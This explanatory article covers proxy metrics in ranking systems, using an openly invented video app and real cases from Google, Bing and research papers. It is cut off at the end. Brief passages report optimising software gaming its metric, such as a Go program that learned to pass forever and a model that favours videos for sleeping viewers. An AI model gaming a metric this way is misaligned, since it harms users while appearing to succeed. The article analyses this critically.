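# Proxy metrics in large ranking systems: why teams rely on them, how they fail and how engineers guard against it

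## How a ranking system turns a goal into numbers

A ranking system is software that scores candidate items for a person or a query and shows them in order of score. Search engines rank web pages, shops rank products, and social networks and video apps rank posts. A phone screen shows only a handful of the billions of items on a large platform, so the order largely determines what people see.

The purpose a ranking system is built to serve is its true objective. A search engine should leave the searcher with an answer, and a news feed should perhaps leave the reader better informed. Usually nobody can measure the true objective, or at least not for every item and every person, so engineers choose something they can record and use it as a stand-in, called a proxy metric. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by academics and by staff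 of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, argues that most metrics are proxies in this sense, because a measurement rarely captures everything people mean by a value.

Most proxy metrics in feeds come from engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. Stray and colleagues count behaviour as engagement only if somebody believes it correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. That belief can be wrong, since the system records a click even when a person closes the video in disgust four seconds later.

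An invented app makes the rest easier to follow. Marlow is a video app with 10 million daily users, and its owners want people to feel, the next day, that their time on it was well spent. Its engineers can't ask ten million people about every video, so they record clicks, minutes watched and likes. (Marlow's numbers are made up. The machinery is standard.)

### From request to log

When Ana opens Marlow, her phone sends a request and the server looks up her recent history. Marlow's library holds 200 million videos, too many to score carefully, so a fast but fairly crude step called candidate generation cuts them to 1,000. The number of candidates varies widely among real systems. Stray and colleagues give a typical range of a few hundred to a few thousand, and *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports roughly 1,000 out of billions. At the video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender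 System Interventions* (2026), several million videos remain after this step.

In the notes to the code of its For You feed, X (2026) describes a quick way to select posts for scoring. The system keeps in memory recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find other posts, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system then fetches the posts whose lists have the largest dot product with the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from authors the user has blocked. The system never scores the posts this stage misses, even if they are good.

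Next, a model estimates how Ana would behave towards each remaining candidate. X lists fifteen predicted actions, among them liking, replying, reposting and lingering on a post, but also muting, blocking and reporting its author. A ranking formula, the rule that combines predicted behaviours and other signals into one score for each item, then takes over. On X it has the form

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ),

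with negative weights for the unwelcome actions. TikTok's formula, which Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote from leaked documents, has the same shape, with expected playing time added in alongside the probabilities.

Marlow's shorter formula is 1 × the chance of a click, plus 0.5 × the expected minutes watched, plus 10 × the chance of a like. Here are three of Ana's candidates.

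| Video | Chance of a click | Expected minutes | Chance of a like | Score | Viewers who would call it time well spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to fix a dripping tap (4 minutes) | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 80% |
| "You won't believe what this plumber found" (8 minutes) | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Documentary on a city's waterworks (40 minutes) | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 60% |

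The expected minutes are an average over everyone who sees the thumbnail, including people who scroll past. The last column covers only those who watch, and nobody at Marlow can see it. The formula ranks the documentary first, the plumber teaser second and the tap tutorial last, but ranking by the hidden column would put the tutorial first and the teaser last.

Milli and colleagues write the prediction for each behaviour as a sum of four terms, y = v + b + ξ + e, where v is the item's true value to the user on reflection, b is the user's bias towards that behaviour on that item regardless of its value, ξ is estimation noise from limited training data, and e is the effort the producer has put into provoking the behaviour. The system has only y, so it can't separate the four terms in a prediction of 0.30. A teaser with a low v and a carefully written title can therefore beat a useful video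 on clicks.

Many systems then adjust the scores by comparing items or applying the platform's own rules. X lowers a post's score if its author already appears in the list. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a single post through the code X released in 2025. They found that a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score under the code's default settings, which X can override in production. Other signals also affect the ranking, such as estimates that a post is clickbait or comes from a fake account. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray as saying that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement."

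Marlow shows Ana the list and logs what it showed, in which position, and what she did. That log becomes training data. The system in *Related Pins at Pinterest* also learned from past engagement, and one component memorised which results people had engaged with for a given image. The engineers report that this component raised engagement significantly but also introduced feedback loops. A feedback loop can form in Marlow because a video it never shows collects no clicks, so the next model has no click data that would favour showing it.

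### Label, score and test

A ranking system can use the same metric in three ways, although people speak of "the metric" as if it had only one use. Minutes watched, for example, can be the label a model learns to predict, part of the score that orders the items, and the measure the team uses to decide whether to release a change. The same error in the metric does different damage in each use.

Training adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels, which are the outcomes recorded in the log. If Marlow's app records a click whenever a thumb brushes a thumbnail during scrolling, the model learns to predict brushes, and more data only makes it better at predicting them. Checking its accuracy won't expose the fault, since the check uses the same labels. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount a similar medical case. Researchers looked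 for the entries in patients' records that best predicted a stroke, and several of the strongest were things like an accidental injury or a colonoscopy. The records contained billing codes rather than strokes themselves, and those codes exist only for people who reach a doctor and get tested, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care. Label errors can also affect some groups more than others. Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly, reading time overstates how satisfied they are.

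A ranking can be wrong even when every prediction behind its scores is right. Even if all the probabilities in Marlow's table were exact, the formula would still treat one like as worth 20 minutes of viewing. Behavioural data can't show whether that exchange rate is correct, so people have to choose it. Milli and colleagues describe employees setting weights from A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. On the platform described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, business goals determine the weights. If Marlow doubles the weight on likes to 20, the tutorial rises to 0.85 and overtakes the teaser at 0.80, though no prediction has changed. A bad weight harms every page immediately, especially at the top of the list, because sorting moves up whatever the formula overrates. But it is also easy to correct. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*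 (2026), X's published weight for a reply went from 13.5 in the 2023 formula to 5.0 in August 2026.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or the new version of a system and compares their metrics. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the change. *PinRec* (2025) describes a typical case, in which Pinterest tested a new candidate generator on its home feed. Several groups of live users got the generator, each with a different balance between saving images and clicking on them, while control groups did not get it. The engineers compared saves, clicks and time spent.

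An error in the test metric affects the ranking indirectly, through the changes a team chooses to release. Suppose Marlow releases any change that raises minutes per user. It would start the next video automatically if that added 1%, and reject a clear "you're all caught up" message that reduced minutes by 1%, even if people liked it. Each effect is small, but the decisions all favor more viewing, and thirty releases that each add 1% compound to about 35% more. The test can't show whether users are happier as a result. Engineers also can't undo the accumulated effect by resetting a single number, as they could with a weight.

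The test is also the best chance to catch a mistake in the label or the score, provided that it measures something else. *Optimizing things*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a team that trains a film recommender to predict star ratings, reduces the prediction error, releases the new model and sees its user metrics fall. The team at least finds out about the problem. If Marlow trained on minutes, ranked by minutes and tested on minutes, all its numbers could improve while the hidden column in the table got worse.

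### Watching people and asking them

An A/B test is online measurement: it records what people do on the live system. Offline measurement, in the sense that matters most here, takes results away from the live system and has people judge them. The judge is often a rater, a person paid to judge results against written guidelines. (Engineers also say "offline" when they run a new model over stored logs, which Stray and colleagues describe as the usual step before an A/B test. Stored clicks are still clicks, so that check inherits their faults.)

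Neither kind replaces the other. *Optimizing things* estimates that a two-week A/B test gives about one bit of information, which is which version won. A blind comparison by human judges is quicker and also gives reasons, such as one algorithm doing badly on popular titles, but the judges are not the real users. On Marlow, a rater would notice that the plumber teaser never delivers what its title promises, but could not tell whether Ana has a dripping tap. Surveys avoid that problem by asking real users, though a platform can survey only a very small fraction of them.

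### Goodhart's law and three kinds of gaming

A proxy metric that was good when a team chose it may not stay good. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in the early 1970s central banks looked for monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. In "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

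The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since he wrote only of a tendency. The weaker claim seems safer for ranking systems. Minutes watched still gives some information about a video after a team has made it the target, just less than before, and how much less depends on the case. The law applies unusually directly to machine learning, though. Training a model means pushing a measured quantity up or down, so, as Thomas and Uminsky observe, the measure is the target by definition.

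Metric gaming means raising a metric without serving the true objective. Sometimes the optimising software does this without anyone intending it. Thomas and Uminsky mention a re-creation of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed passing. Marlow's equivalent would be a model that learns to recommend long, soothing videos late at night, because viewers' watch time keeps accumulating after they fall asleep. Nobody would find this behaviour by reading the code.

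Teams game metrics too, usually under pressure to hit a number. When England set waiting-time targets for emergency departments in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were. At Marlow, a product team with a quarterly target for clicks could get more real clicks by making the thumbnails bigger and harder to scroll past, without improving the videos.

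Outside publishers also game the metric, and their effort is the e in the equation above. Thomas and Uminsky list fake clicks, reviews and followers, along with marketplaces that sell them. Much of the gaming is more ordinary. The maker of Marlow's tap tutorial, for example, notices that minutes count and stretches four minutes of advice to ten. Keeping the formula secret may slow this kind of gaming, but it doesn't help with the model that has learned to rank for sleepers or the team with the quarterly target, because both are inside the system.

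## Why teams come to depend on the metrics they optimise

Marlow's engineers know that minutes watched are a poor proxy for time well spent. They use minutes anyway because the measurements they would prefer are slow and expensive, and in a test of ordinary size often don't show whether a change is good or bad. Once several teams have built their plans around minutes, it also becomes hard for any one team to stop using them.

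### What a click costs

People produce clicks just by using the product. Suppose Marlow shows each of its 10 million users 50 videos a day. Its servers log 500 million decisions a day to watch or scroll past. A rater who earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on a video costs $1 per judgement, so checking even one in a thousand of those decisions would cost $500,000 a day. Storing logs costs money too. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016), which describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing evaluates its metrics, reports that about four years of Bing's compressed logs take up dozens of petabytes. But a search engine needs most of those logs anyway to train its models and find faults, so counting the clicks in them adds little cost.

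Teams rely on proxy metrics partly because they provide so much training data. An internal Google presentation published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) describes using "hundreds of billions of examples of past user behavior" to predict what searchers will do next, up from thousands of training examples.

Teams use proxy metrics in testing because they give results quickly. Craswell and Radlinski (2013), researchers at Bing, wanted an experiment on live users to give the right answer quickly without making search worse for those users. A pop-up asking whether people had found what they wanted would be intrusive, so the researchers watched what people clicked and what they typed next. Clicks can also show whether someone who types "florida songs" wants songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida, which a paid judge would have to guess.

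Most teams can't wait long enough to measure long-term outcomes. *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, a guide from Microsoft's experimentation group, gives the example of the share of people active in a month, which a team could begin to calculate only after running a test for several months. A change's effect on the share price is even harder to measure, since nobody can observe what the price would have been without the change. Sometimes teams also have little besides user behaviour to go on. *What Matters in a Measure?* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024), a paper by three Microsoft researchers and a former colleague, notes that a provider of private email can't normally show messages to raters, so evaluation has generally relied on what users do.

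AI is making judgements cheaper, and Thomas and colleagues expect significant savings from labels produced by large language models. In December 2018 the Google engineer Eric Lehman had already told colleagues that, judging by the language model BERT, learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback. In the email thread that followed, *thought for the holidays*, Grushetsky (2019) was "pretty sure" that NavBoost, a Google ranking signal built from user feedback in the form of past clicks, did more for clicks by itself than the rest of ranking.

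### How many users a test needs

A useful metric also has to be sensitive, which means it readily shows the real effect of a product change in an experiment of practical size and length. Sensitivity depends on how much users differ from one another. If some people watch Marlow for two minutes a day and others for four hours, two random groups will have slightly different averages even when both see the same version. The effect of a change has to be distinguishable from that chance difference.

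The sample-size rule follows in a few steps. With n users in each group and a standard deviation of σ between users, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By convention, a gap counts as significant if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. For a real effect to clear that bar in 80% of tests, the usual requirement, it has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, which makes 2.8. Setting the effect δ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

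n ≈ 16σ²/δ².

The number of users therefore grows as the variance, σ², divided by the square of the effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

Suppose Marlow's users watch 40 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 63 minutes. To detect a 2% change, which is 48 seconds, Marlow needs about 100,000 users in each group. A 0.1% change is 20 times smaller, so detecting it takes 400 times as many users, or 40 million in each group. Marlow has only 10 million users, and the smallest change it could reliably detect with all of them in a single test is about 0.3%. Smaller changes still matter, because thirty undetected losses of 0.1% add up to about 3%.

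Engineers can detect smaller changes with the same number of users by choosing a metric that varies less relative to its average. Microsoft suggests, for example, averaging the logarithm of time spent, with a cap, instead of time itself. A yes-or-no metric can help too. If 80% of Marlow's users play at least one video on a given day, detecting a 0.1% change in that share takes 4 million users in each group, a tenth as many as it would take for minutes.

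Changes in rare events are much harder to detect. If one user in 200 deletes the app during a test, Marlow needs about 8 million people in each group to detect a 2% change in deletions, again more than it has. Deleting the app is surely better evidence of dissatisfaction than skipping a video, but the test would usually miss a change of that size. Surveys are limited by how few people answer them. If 1% of Marlow's users respond and 60% of those say their time was well spent, the smallest change that a test on all its users can reliably detect is about 1.5%, five times the figure for minutes.

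### Metrics that rarely rise

Even an enormous sample is no use if the product change doesn't affect the metric. Microsoft therefore splits sensitivity into two factors:

chance of detecting an effect = chance that a real effect exists × chance of detecting it if it does.

The sample-size rule covers the second factor. Microsoft calls the first movement probability, meaning how often the changes a team tests really move the metric. Its experimenters find that in a well-optimised product, top-level metrics such as days active or sessions per user are very hard to improve in a short time but can fall easily. A slightly better ranking will rarely persuade someone to open an app on an extra day in a given fortnight, while a broken one can drive people away at once.

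Suppose Marlow runs 100 tests, and the changes really affect clicks in 40 of them but days active in only two. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the team will find about 32 of the effects on clicks and one or two of those on days active. About 5% of the tests with no real effect will also appear significant by chance. For days active, the metric closest to what Marlow's owners want, that adds about five false positives, so most of the significant results would be wrong. An engineer who has to report progress each quarter will understandably prefer clicks.

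Microsoft's guide advises teams to keep the top-level metrics as guardrails and look for improvement in proxies that move more often. This is reasonable, but frequent movement is no evidence that a proxy tracks the true objective. Bigger thumbnails, for example, would probably move Marlow's clicks every time. The guide therefore also recommends testing a proxy on past experiments whose effect on users the company already knows.

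At Bing, a panel of analysts supplied those verdicts by reviewing each experiment with its owner, using user studies and feedback as well as metrics. Dmitriev and Wu call this process slow and expensive, but they found that they couldn't simply count every released feature as a success, because teams sometimes release infrastructure that users never notice, or a step towards something bigger. A team that adopted clicks to avoid expensive judgements therefore still needs some to find out whether clicks were a good choice.

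### One number for many teams

A shared metric also helps teams coordinate. Thomas and colleagues argue that organisations measure search to demonstrate value, to motivate improvement and to communicate, and that the first two depend on communication. "Better search" is too vague to plan around until people agree how they would recognise it and what they would give up for it. Once they agree, an engineer can show that a change was worth making, and a manager can reward similar work.

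Dmitriev and Wu describe how a shared metric divides up the work. A search engine may choose nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) as its key metric. nDCG adds up the quality labels of the results, giving less weight to results further down the page, and compares the total with that of the best possible order. The crawling, indexing, ranking and spelling teams are then each responsible for a share of the overall improvement. None of them has to define a satisfied searcher, but they now compete for credit. Grushetsky recalled that Google engineers outside the NavBoost team had complained that it was "stealing wins".

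Working without an agreed metric is often worse, because the team has to argue about what to build, and seniority or confidence may settle the argument. In Microsoft's account, leaders set goals for metrics and let teams test their own ideas, which gives a junior engineer's idea a chance of being chosen over a senior manager's. Experts' expectations also need testing. Thomas and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and others, who tried 26 combinations of supposed improvements to a research search engine. Most of the gains did not simply add up, and some combinations made the results worse overall.

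An exchange at Google shows both the value of a metric and its limits. In December 2018 Vint Cerf, who helped invent the internet's basic protocols, told Benedict Gomes, then head of search, that Google had failed on one of his queries while Bing had found the answer. Cerf thought Google was "forgetting a lot of old stuff". Gomes replied that systematic comparisons put Google ahead. He later testified that checking Cerf's impression would also take a systematic evaluation (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). He was right that one query proves very little, whoever types it. But Gomes had also told Cerf that Google's push for fresher results might be reducing their relevance somewhat, and an overall lead over Bing could not rule that out.

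### When the number becomes the goal

Thomas and colleagues argue that any sufficiently influential metric changes the organisation that uses it, because people work to raise the number and neglect what it stands for. They illustrate Goodhart's law with a Soviet cartoon of a factory that meets its target for the weight of nails by making one gigantic nail. In search, a team maximising time on page might make pages hard to read. If a team maximises use of the search box, that use might rise because search is so poor that people need several attempts, or because another part of the product is broken. Small differences in the formula also matter. A target for the average usefulness of results discourages a system from including risky ones, while a target for total usefulness encourages it to include anything with the slightest chance of helping.

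Thomas and colleagues add that by about 2016 YouTube and Facebook had become so good at raising engagement that their systems tended to radicalise and infuriate users. They rely on other people's work for this much larger claim.

Thomas and colleagues also give evidence from Bing. Around 2010 the part of Microsoft that included Bing was losing about $2 billion a year. Bing had very little market share and no real revenue to go by, so it judged search quality by nDCG, using labels from crowd workers, and people up to board level committed themselves to that metric. Then clear mistakes appeared. For the query "mahjong" in July 2011, raters preferred the Wikipedia article, as the guidelines told them to, while searchers overwhelmingly clicked on a site where they could play the game. Such examples were fairly easy to find, but it was hard to get everyone to accept a loss on the metric that mattered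 most, a problem Thomas and colleagues call lock-in.

The story is a colleague's recollection, though click data from the time supports the example. Here the entrenched metric came from human judgement and click data revealed the error, so a company can come to depend on raters' scores as well as on engagement. Changing a metric also takes technical work. Bing used to need about 100 hours of processing to see how a new metric would have behaved in 100 past experiments. Dmitriev and Wu's system of stored results cut that to about five hours.

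### Google's dispute over query growth

In early 2019 Google's search and advertising staff disagreed over whether search should have a target for query growth. More queries generally mean more revenue, but they are an ambiguous sign of quality, because people may search again whether Google has helped or failed them. Emails from both sides became exhibits in the US government's antitrust case.

In *Getting ridiculous* (2019), Gomes and two senior colleagues, Nick Fox and Shashi Thakur, discussed finance staff's desire for more daily users on desktop computers in Germany and the United States. Thakur refused to promise a precise number because he had no means of reaching one. The ads team, by contrast, could tune a model to raise revenue per thousand queries. Fox compared Google to a factory in which ads staff controlled the price of each widget and search staff controlled the quantity. He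 wrote that ads had a clear objective and pursued it systematically, while search was not concentrating on quantity to the same extent. He still thought search had the better approach, and noted that the ads approach had also produced two and a half screens of ads on mobile.

A draft company goal was to increase commercial queries by 2% in 2019. Thakur pointed out that the search team was also trying to help people finish tasks in fewer queries, which could reduce the count before it led people to search more often. Suppose 1,000 people each have one thing to look up and need 1.5 queries on average. If an improvement to search reduces that average to 1.2, the total falls from 1,500 to 1,200, and people would have to look up 25% more things to restore it. A short test measures the drop immediately but may end before people start looking up more things. Fox proposed leaving such efficiency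 gains out of the count. Thakur objected that it was the same product and the same user. The published goal did omit the 2% figure, but only because a colleague feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations.

In *CONFIDENTIAL*, Fisher (2019) forwarded Gomes a message from Jerry Dischler of the ads group. Dischler had declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, over search revenue, and named weak query growth as one of three causes. The next morning Gomes wrote that search was "getting too close to the money", although in the same email he called query growth a good thing to aspire to.

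Seven weeks later the ads team had met its revenue goals, but Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, told Gomes that queries were still weak and that the annual plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". In an annoyed draft reply, Gomes wrote that Google could easily raise queries for a while in ways that hurt users, and that even if it chose not to, queries would have "a subtly bad effect as a launch metric". A launch metric helps a company decide which changes to release. If Google used queries this way, a better spelling corrector would count as a loss because it saved people a second search, and a slightly confusing results page would count as a gain, without anyone intending to make search worse.

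Gomes testified in 2023 that he had written the draft in a moment of annoyance and didn't believe he had sent it. He said he would never have considered switching off spelling correction, his example of an easy way to raise queries, and that the ads team also wanted to keep users for the long run. A company spokesperson told Gizmodo, for its article *New Google Trial Docs May Explain Why Search Sucks So Bad Now*, that Google's ads systems do not affect its unpaid results. That doesn't address the question Gomes had raised, whether a growth target would influence what search engineers chose to release. The emails are good evidence that the pressure existed and that the head of search expected it to do harm, but they don't establish that Google released a worse search engine to get more queries. The ads team certainly kept asking for more queries. In a May 2019 email, which the U.S. Department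 of Justice released in September 2023, Dischler wrote that "We're neutral to mechanism as long as we can reverse the loss" of desktop queries, though he also hoped to find growth that would improve the product.

Gomes and Raghavan eventually agreed on another metric, "semantic user needs", which groups similar queries from one visit and counts them once. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" adds two queries but only one need. Gomes explained that this count should rise when Google serves more varied needs, even if the number of queries falls. The metric removes the reward for making people repeat a search, but it would still rise if a change tempted them into an unrelated search they had no use for.

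## What clicks and viewing time fail to record

The number of clicks an item gets depends partly on where it appears on the screen, an effect researchers call position bias. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, and they rarely click on something they haven't looked at.

Click counts don't show whether people chose a link for its quality or its position. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes of a conversation with an expert witness in the antitrust case, describes an early Google ranking signal that compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google showed it. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second. It would still get more clicks because it came first, and the signal would help keep it there. A Google engineer developed a version that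 took position into account.

*InfoRank* (2024) warns that a model trained on raw clicks may mainly learn the order in which the old system displayed items, and that popular items gain a similar unearned advantage. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people judged songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical runs. A song's quality, which the researchers measured in a control group, poorly predicted its popularity.

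### Correcting clicks for position

Engineers can correct much of the position bias in clicks if they know how likely people are to look at each position. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) calls this likelihood the propensity and weights each click by its inverse, a method known as inverse propensity scoring.

Suppose 1,000 people search for a currency converter. Of these, 90% look at the first link, and 40% of those find it relevant and click, so it gets 360 clicks. Only 50% look at the second link, but 60% of those find it relevant and click, so it gets 300. By raw clicks, the first link ranks higher. Dividing each link's clicks by its propensity (the share of people who looked at it) gives the clicks it would have got if everyone had looked. That is 360/0.9 = 400 for the first link and 300/0.5 = 600 for the second, so the second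 link ranks higher after the correction.

The same weights can also be used to compare whole rankings. Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. The present order scores 1 × 400 + 2 × 600 = 1,600, and swapping the links gives 1 × 600 + 2 × 400 = 1,400. With raw clicks, the present order would score 960 and the swapped order 1,020, so the system would keep the worse order.

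To estimate the propensities, or how often people look at each position, the researchers ran a small experiment that randomly moved lower results into first place. If the second result gets 540 clicks per 1,000 searches when moved to first place and 300 when left in second, people look at second place about 56% as often as first (300/540). Only these ratios matter for choosing between rankings. The method substantially improved the results of a working search engine.

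Reweighting clicks to correct for how often people see each position rests on some strong assumptions. People must have some chance of seeing every relevant result. If nobody scrolls to position 200, there are no clicks there to reweight, and if one person in 500 does, a single stray tap counts as 500 clicks. The simplest version also assumes that people click on a result they have looked at if and only if it is relevant to them. Someone who clicks the top link only because they trust Google's order breaks that assumption, although a more complex model of clicking can allow for this.

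Clicks also depend on the rest of the list, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) points out. A person who has found one good converter may ignore another that is just as good. The paper notes that an established correction method works on simulated clicks but less well on real logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu.

Even with a perfect correction, Google would learn only how many people would click on each currency converter, not whether they got the right exchange rate.

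### Clicks come before the experience

A click happens before the experience it is supposed to measure. When Ana clicks on a video on Marlow, she has seen only its title and thumbnail, so the click records what she expected. In the earlier table, 10 of every 100 people who see the tap tutorial click on it, and 8 of those 10 would call it time well spent. The plumber teaser gets 30 clicks from 100 people, but only 6 of the 30 would call it time well spent. The teaser therefore scores three times as high on clicks, even though it satisfies fewer people and disappoints 24, compared with 2 for the tutorial.

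Clickbait does well when a system ranks by clicks, because nothing that happens after the tap can reduce the click count. A more exciting title helps a video even if the video is no better. Correcting for position doesn't fix this, because that title would get more clicks from the same place on the screen.

According to the notes of the Nayak call, Google avoids simply predicting clicks for a similar reason: they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for improving the user's experience. But Google's NavBoost still uses the latest 13 months of clicks, according to the same notes.

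### From clicks to minutes

An obvious remedy is to measure what happens after the click. Dwell time is how long someone stays on a page or post, and watch time is how long they watch a video. In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching over those that merely attracted clicks.

Watch time counts against Marlow's teaser, but not enough to rank it below the tutorial. Dividing the expected minutes in the table by the chance of a click shows that people who click watch, on average, 2 of the teaser's 8 minutes, 3 of the tutorial's 4 and 20 of the documentary's 40. But three times as many people click on the teaser as on the tutorial, so it still gets twice as many minutes of viewing per person who sees the thumbnail.

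Ranking by minutes watched also favours long videos. The tutorial can add at most four minutes per viewing, however good it is, while a documentary that people abandon halfway adds 20. Marlow could instead use the share of each video watched. That would put the tutorial first, the documentary second and the teaser last, the same order as the hidden column. But it would also put a ten-second clip above all three, because most people finish it before deciding whether they like it.

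For web pages, it isn't clear whether more time is better. Someone may spend five minutes on an article because it is good or because they can't find the exchange rate in it. Someone who gets the rate from the first line leaves after four seconds, and so does someone who sees at once that the page is useless. A search engine could ignore visits shorter than, say, 30 seconds to exclude clicks on useless pages, but it would also lose some visits in which people quickly found what they needed.

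### Two selves and one record of behaviour

People also keep watching after they stop getting anything out of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

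Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which they call the moreishness of the content, and if it does, the next video starts without any further thought. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Each video is worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each video also takes time that would be worth W to the user if spent on something else.

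A session therefore has a part the user wants, followed by a part the user doesn't. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, each adding v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) videos, each costing W. Adding them up gives

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the total utility would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. The platform observes session length but not utility. The following example uses Marlow with v = 3 and W = 1.

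| Content | p | q | Videos per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Even more moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 18 |

Marlow can raise the average session from five videos to nine by making its content more moreish or by making it interesting for longer. The first change cuts utility from 10 to 6, and the second raises it to 18. An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same increase for both, so the team would happily release either.

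If Marlow keeps making its videos more moreish, the average session eventually reaches 15 videos and Ana's utility falls to zero. Just past that point, she expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions always come at the point of zero utility. The team would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. With millions of users who each have a different limit, I expect departures would be spread out over time and hard to connect with any one change.

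This happens even though the platform in the model wants to make its users happy, because it assumes that longer sessions do so. Content can also score well on session length without being moreish, by holding people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The researchers give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Engagement is sometimes a good guide. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available. Moreishness and value can also rise together for a while, as they might with a well-made drama series. The log doesn't show which case applies, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are after a session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content probably has high value but is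 also very moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay.

The model is a theory of how engagement can mislead, and it doesn't show how often it does. It assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones and that people accurately predict what they will get from a visit. Someone who underestimates how hard it will be to stop could keep opening the app even though the visits leave them worse off, so in practice the cold-turkey point may come later, or never.

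### Favourites that engagement misses

Engagement can mislead even when people have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose what they like best from two recommended items and the option of doing something else. Engagement is how often they choose a recommendation, and utility is how much they get from their choice. Choosing a mildly pleasant video therefore raises engagement as much as choosing the best one they have seen all year.

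Items in the model are either popular or niche. For example, a popular item might be worth 1 to everyone, while a niche item is worth 99 to one user in 100 and −1 to the rest, for an average of zero. The model also adds some random variation to the value of every option on each visit. If a niche item's fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items. When shown two popular items, users, including the fans, already choose one on about 84% of visits, so finding the few fans hardly raises the total.

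Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that begins by showing one popular item and one niche item. The niche item stays only while the user's choices suggest that they are a fan. About 91% of users who aren't fans don't choose it the first time, and from then on they see only popular items. To find the fans, the policy therefore shows most users just one slightly worse page.

A platform that counted only the current page would lose 10.6% of its engagement this way. With a discount factor of 0.99, where each page counts 1% less than the one before, the loss is 0.12% and average utility rises by 53.4%.

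The 53% average gain depends on an assumption that I doubt holds for many real tastes. Almost all of the gain goes to the fans, and the model makes each fan's enjoyment larger as fans become rarer, so the average doesn't shrink. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform didn't know the values in advance and tastes varied more smoothly. Showing a mixture for a trial period still brought large gains in utility for little loss of engagement, provided that liking for the niche was concentrated in relatively few people. The general result therefore seems more trustworthy than the size of the gain. A team at Marlow would not see the gain in its usual metrics, which would show at most the tiny loss of engagement.

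### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. But a finding like this can't separate the effect of a ranking system from people's own choices, because users who enjoy such posts may follow accounts that post them.

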